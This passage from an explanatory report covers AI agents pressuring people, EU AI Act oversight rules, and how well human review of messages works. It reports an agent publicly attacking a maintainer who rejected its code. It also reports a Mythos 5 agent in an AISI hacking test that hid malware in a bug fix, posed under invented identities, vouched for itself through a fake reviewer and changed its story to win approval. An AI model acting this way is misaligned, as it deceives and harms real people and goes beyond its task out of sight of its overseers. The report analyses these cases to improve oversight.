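Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI.

The 5% seems about right. Shambaugh's analysis of the agent's activity shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours after starting. The long posts also followed one another too fast for a person to have researched and written them by hand. Their polished style was unlike the operator's misspelt prose.

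This evidence is much weaker on whether the operator ordered the attack, because an order takes only seconds to type and nobody else has seen the messages between operator and agent. The agent later wrote that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but in the same comment it seemed confused about whether it had deployed itself. The operator is anonymous, has a motive to play down any involvement, and left the agent running for days after the attack. But the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted a fight. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable guess, but a complete message log could overturn it.

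Even if the operator's statement is true, the operator had given the agent a goal and very loose limits. The agent already had permission to publish whatever it wrote about its work and to answer people without checking first, so it needed no further approval from anyone to carry out the attack.

According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. This is a weaker example, because a complaint isn't necessarily an attempt to reverse a decision.

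### Fake identities in a security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

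| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The actions included both technical attacks and attempts to persuade people, and most came from one sustained run by a single Mythos 5 agent. Gooding summarises this 34.5-hour run in *UK Cyber Test*. The agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional test scenario and found a real software project that happened to match. It wrongly concluded that changing the project's code would get it into the simulated network. The change needed a maintainer's approval, which the agent tried to get in roughly the following way.

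1. It proposed a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside and declared the fix ready to accept.
2. It wrote to the project's two maintainers under invented names to press for approval.
3. Another user tested the code safely and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this, and a second fake account that it controlled posed as an independent reviewer and supported the denial, according to the extracts from AISI's technical report that Willison published.
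4. It edited its earlier posts and presented the malicious code as an accidental leftover. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that it used a second identity to vouch for this explanation too.

The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence that the run had harmed anyone.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In a similar episode from the same tests, GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended an account that agents had been using, and Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

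No one reviewed these messages before the agents sent them. AISI had no system for monitoring the runs live, and found out on 28 July because a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the messages had already reached real people.

### Whether the agents adapted to replies

If MJ Rathbun was running a persuasion loop, it barely got past the first turn. The agent read a refusal and changed its approach once, by responding with a public attack. Its next big change was the apology, but by then it was no longer trying to get the code accepted. The operator may also have prompted the apology by telling the agent "you should act more professional" when it reported the angry reaction to its post.

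The agent in AISI's test went further by changing its story at least twice after people challenged it, while still pursuing the same approval without human advice. This was a short closed loop aimed at a handful of people. It needed no proxy for success, because the maintainer's acceptance of the code was itself the goal.

The agent wasn't persuasive even with good feedback. It first claimed that the code did nothing harmful, then that the harmful part was an accident, so a maintainer who saw both claims had good reason to doubt them.

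Both agents adapted within a single dispute, but AISI also found early signs that agents could carry lessons from one attempt to the next. Agents in separate runs found and reused logins and instructions that earlier agents had left on public pages. However, the published findings don't mention any record of which messages had worked on people.

### How much the two cases can show

AISI's test came close to inviting the agents to misbehave. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. Human hackers routinely trick people into giving them access, and AISI hadn't told the agents not to do this. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the instructions had also ruled out the intended way into the network. AISI accepts that this mistake may have pushed the agents towards more extreme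 methods, but says that in some runs they acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI also can't tell to what extent the agent treated its targets as real people rather than as part of the exercise. If it treated them as part of the exercise, the run is weaker evidence that it would deceive people in ordinary use. But the maintainers were real people, and an agent that mistook them for part of an exercise could still send them the same messages.

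The agent in Shambaugh's case had an ordinary job on the internet, so the objection about test conditions doesn't apply to it. However, its operator may have directed it to pressure him. AISI's case doesn't raise that doubt, because its staff reviewed all 212,840 messages from the 122 runs. Since each case largely avoids the other's weakness, together they make it likely that current agents can start pressuring people without direction, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

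AISI's ten runs can't be used to estimate a general rate, because the conditions were unusual and the runs weren't independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that unauthorised behaviour across several developers' agents suggests a persistent problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. He may be right about unauthorised behaviour in general, but most of the evidence of deceiving people in AISI's test comes from one model.

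There is no reliable estimate of how often OpenClaw agents put pressure on people unprompted, either. Shambaugh says the software had spread to hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so one prominent attack suggests that such behaviour was rare. But other cases may have gone unreported, because someone without his blog, technical knowledge and time to investigate might never find out that a misleading private message came from an agent.

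Both agents focused on very few people, and both failed. Their audience was tiny compared with that of a campaign that reaches millions, but an agent that fools one maintainer could still affect a great many users, because maintainers decide what goes into software that other people install, often automatically. AISI says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being vigilant.

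### Oversight that starts from the wrong list

If an organisation carefully reviewed messages only from AI systems meant to persuade people, such as fundraising agents or advertising tools, it would miss MJ Rathbun, which its operator had set up to fix bugs, and the agents in AISI's test, whose job was to break into a simulated network. Reading their instructions wouldn't have helped much, because the published instructions don't ask for persuasion.

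Checking what an agent can do, such as publishing posts, writing to strangers or opening accounts, would be more useful. AISI is doing this by tightening limits on internet access and adding live monitoring that can block actions. The organisers of AI Village similarly required agents to request approval for unsolicited outreach. A rule like that would have applied to the messages AISI's agent sent to the maintainers.

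A rule requiring human approval for unsolicited outreach might not have applied to the attack on Shambaugh. The agent, MJ Rathbun, published its post on a blog its operator had told it to keep and linked to the post in a discussion of its own proposal, so neither step was clearly unsolicited outreach. A broader rule could have required approval for anything the agent wrote about a named person, but someone would still have had to read the requests, and this operator had told the agent not to ask.

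## What human review the law requires and what a reviewer can check

The law usually lets an operator tell an AI agent to answer people without getting approval first. The European Union's AI Act has unusually detailed rules on human oversight, but even these don't require a person to approve each persuasive message. The Act bans some manipulative systems and requires people to supervise systems meant to influence votes. Most other persuasion falls outside both rules.

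### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act applies only if several conditions hold at once. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, breaks the article into its parts, which come to roughly this:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
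3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. Somebody therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Because the ban includes the words "or the effect", it can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. It could cover a system that discovered a deceptive technique by itself, as the ticket-booking model did when it learned to talk users out of their trips. But the ban also requires significant harm, and missing a trip is rarely that serious.

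The harm condition narrows the ban considerably. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers in particular to serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. A chatbot that talks someone into putting their savings into a fraud would probably qualify, but a voter who believes a lie about a candidate suffers no harm of that kind. The words "in particular" leave room for other harms, but the European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* criticizes the official guidelines on the ban for lacking concrete examples about elections.

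If a system meets all the conditions of the ban, using it is illegal even if a person approves every message. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the ban took effect, however, no authority had announced any enforcement, according to a companion article from the Future of Privacy Forum.

### Systems meant to influence votes

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. A high-risk system is legal, but the companies that supply and use it have extra duties. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one.

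In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively (Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*). Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its purpose is to influence votes and people are directly exposed to its output. This applies whether or not the system succeeds, and whether a party or an advocacy group runs it.

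The second condition creates an exception for campaign administration. Software that schedules rallies or predicts which past donors will give again is not high-risk, because voters never see its output. Software that only analyses voters might also be exempt if considered on its own. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* argues that it should count as high-risk when its results feed directly into messages to voters. The draft partly does this by treating linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A campaign therefore couldn't avoid the rules just by splitting its loop into one program that measures responses and another that writes to people.

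The purpose condition leaves a larger gap. The draft excludes general recommendation systems, such as a social network's feed, even though it states that they can influence political opinions. It also excludes general chatbots with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. A chatbot trained on its users' approval could flatter millions of people about their political views without anyone intending it to affect a vote.

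### What the overseers have to do

Article 14 sets duties for the companies that build high-risk systems. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* explains that the overseer must be able to monitor the system and detect problems, and must know enough about it to avoid relying on it too much. Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to override the system's output or stop the system.

*Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the systems and keep the logs for at least six months.

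In the terms used earlier, this is supervision, not message approval. Article 14 of the Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. It generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but it contains no similar rule for messages to voters.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on harmful manipulation |
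| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | The deadline for older generative systems to mark their output as AI-made |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for systems on the Annex III list, including Articles 14 and 26 |

The last of these dates was originally 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed it by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies need weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one had been published by then.

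France's presidential election in April 2027 will therefore take place before the duties apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market in December 2027 will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether a chatbot that keeps retraining itself on voters' responses would count as having changed its design.

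### Three invented systems

Suppose a bicycle shop gives software a budget and a catalogue, and the software writes ads, shows them to people and spends more on the ones that sell bicycles. This is a fully closed loop, and the AI Act doesn't require anyone to read the ads, because selling bicycles isn't on the high-risk list. If the software invents a sale that ends at midnight, the shop may break consumer law, but the harm is probably too small for Article 5 to prohibit it. If it invents a safety certificate for a helmet, the harm could be large enough. The shop's only routine check would be any approval step the advertising platform offers, which may be optional.

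**A chatbot that canvasses voters.** A candidate for mayor uses a chatbot that argues with residents and learns which arguments work. The draft guidelines give a nearly identical chatbot as an example of a high-risk system. The chatbot must already identify itself as AI unless this is obvious. From December 2027, the campaign will also need a trained person with the power to stop it. The law would probably let that person watch a dashboard while the chatbot holds hundreds of conversations, without reading any reply before it goes out.

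**A tool that drafts messages.** The rival candidate's staff use a language model to write replies to voters, and a staff member sends each one. The draft guidelines exclude tools whose text a party reviews and delivers itself. Their stated reason is that such a tool only helps to prepare campaign material and isn't intended to influence the election, but campaign material is meant to influence the election. The better reason is that voters see only what the staff choose to send.

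The sender's involvement also affects whether AI use must be disclosed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for AI that only helps a human representative who delivers the final reply. AI-written text published to inform the public normally needs a label unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

The second campaign therefore has good legal reasons to put a person between the model and the voter, but the draft guidelines don't specify how carefully that person must read. A staff member who sends 2,000 replies in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. The gig workers on the Chinese dating apps, who tapped one of three suggested replies, were in a similar position. The Commission warns, however, that a supplier can't escape the high-risk category simply by adding a requirement for human involvement, so a court might disregard a reviewer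 who approves everything. Until a court does, having somebody click "send" may be the safest course for a campaign that wants few obligations.

### Disclosure in other laws

The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, requires political ads to carry labels identifying who paid for them. It allows online targeting based on personal data only with explicit consent, and bans profiling based on sensitive information such as political opinions or ethnicity. These limits restrict the information about each voter that a persuasion loop may use. The regulation doesn't require anyone to check the claims in the ads.

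California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content, if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person, so an account might again fall outside the law if a human clicks "send".

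China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and required services to remind users that they were talking to AI. It also required a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. This takeover requirement is closer to a duty to intervene than anything in the European rules, but it applies when the user is in danger, so a sales pitch or a political argument would not trigger it.

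### The workload of approving every message

Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each message. She can check 120 an hour, or 960 in an eight-hour day without breaks. A system that sends 20,000 different messages a day would need

*20,000 / 960 = 20.8, or 21 reviewers.*

If reviewers cost £15 an hour, each check costs 12.5 pence. The charity's better email earned 56 pence per recipient, so checking a personal version for every donor would use up more than a fifth of the money. Checking one email sent to everybody costs 12.5 pence in total. Personalisation therefore makes approval expensive, because the cost depends on how many different messages there are.

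A reviewer can read a short message in thirty seconds but can't find out in that time whether it is true. If checking the facts takes five minutes per message, the same system needs 209 reviewers.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

The experimental evidence on human oversight is discouraging. But *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in arguing that the Act relies on oversight when there is no evidence that it works.

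In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when they were worse. A copywriter who knows the charity's patients might notice that a model has invented one, but she is less likely to improve its claims about tax policy.

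People can also miss errors they have the means to catch. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem chosen because the AI tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't, although they had the material they needed to check the AI's answer.

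Today's models make fewer mistakes, but this can make the remaining ones harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading messages is a different task, but if 1% of the 20,000 daily messages were bad and reviewers also missed 30% of those, they would let through 60 of the 200 bad messages every day.

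None of these experiments tested reviewers of persuasive messages. Such messages may be harder to review, because a persuasive falsehood can also convince the reviewer. What a review catches also depends on what reviewers are looking for, as the Zurich team showed when it approved invented identities.

### Other forms of review

| Form of review | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
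| Approving each message | False or offensive wording that the reviewer recognises | Patterns across many messages |
| Reading a sample | Faults that recur | Rare faults, and everything sent before somebody finds a problem |
| Approving templates | False claims in fixed wording | Wording that is false only for some recipients, and anything written live |
| Limits on volume or audience | Runaway sending, and contact with excluded groups | False claims in permitted messages |
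| Stop control | Further harm once somebody has noticed | Everything until then |

A reviewer could judge every message correctly and still miss a problem in who receives it. A loop might learn to send a frightening but accurate appeal mainly to recently widowed donors. Each email would look acceptable, and the reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing who got which version.

Sampling takes much less reviewer time than reading every message. If one message in 1,000 has a particular fault, the system sends 20 faulty messages a day. A reviewer who reads 960 random messages a day, and recognises the fault when she sees it, has a 63% chance of finding it on the first day and a 99% chance within five days. By then 100 people have received a faulty message, which is acceptable if the fault is a clumsy phrase but not if it is advice to stop taking medicine.

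Software can help by choosing which messages a person reads. A filter that flagged the most suspicious 5% would cut 20,000 messages to 1,000, about one reviewer's daily work. But if the system learns from what gets through the filter, it may find a subtler method, as the ticket-booking model did.

Templates suit health reminders and simple ads, but the diabetes trial showed that approved wording can be untrue for the person who receives it. Templates don't work for conversations, although a developer could restrict a chatbot to an approved list of facts.

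Limits are the most dependable of these measures because they work without anybody paying attention. They also slow a loop's learning. By the strict standard used earlier, it takes about 39,000 people per message to detect a difference of one percentage point between two messages' effects. A system that may show each version to only 5,000 people can't reliably detect such small differences, though it can still detect large ones.

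The effectiveness of a stop control depends on what prompts someone to use it. A system that sends 20,000 messages a day would send 60,000 during a three-day delay, which is about how long OpenAI took to act on problems with its April 2025 update.

These measures are more useful together. A charity could start at 900 messages a day, have one person read them all, and raise the limit only while faults stay rare. It would have to keep sampling messages afterwards, because approval of earlier messages is weak evidence about what a system will send as it continues to learn.

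### Operators who ignore the law

A common objection is that only the people who least need rules like these will follow them. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns broke platforms' rules as soon as they opened fake accounts, so an oversight duty is unlikely to have stopped them. The Commission partly accepts this objection in its draft guidelines. It describes the high-risk rules as product safety rules for systems with a legitimate use, and leaves covert foreign interference to other laws.

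But covert operators depend on companies that the law can reach. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* describes proceedings that the Commission opened against TikTok after the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. The proceedings concerned, among other things, whether TikTok had managed the risk of coordinated or automated manipulation of its recommendations. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine companies that supply general-purpose models. Advertising law can have a large effect too. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU when the political advertising regulation began to apply.

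The reply is convincing for campaigns that need a large platform or paid advertising. It is much weaker for private conversations run on a downloaded model, because the model's developer can't see them and an encrypted messaging service can't read them. Google's and Meta's withdrawal might push some political persuasion towards such channels, where nobody has to label it.

Commercial operators are easier for regulators to reach because they have to collect money. The dating-app studio could deceive its users, but it still needed a way to sell them coins. Regulators can pressure the app stores and payment companies that make those sales possible, and doing so doesn't require proving what any chatbot said.
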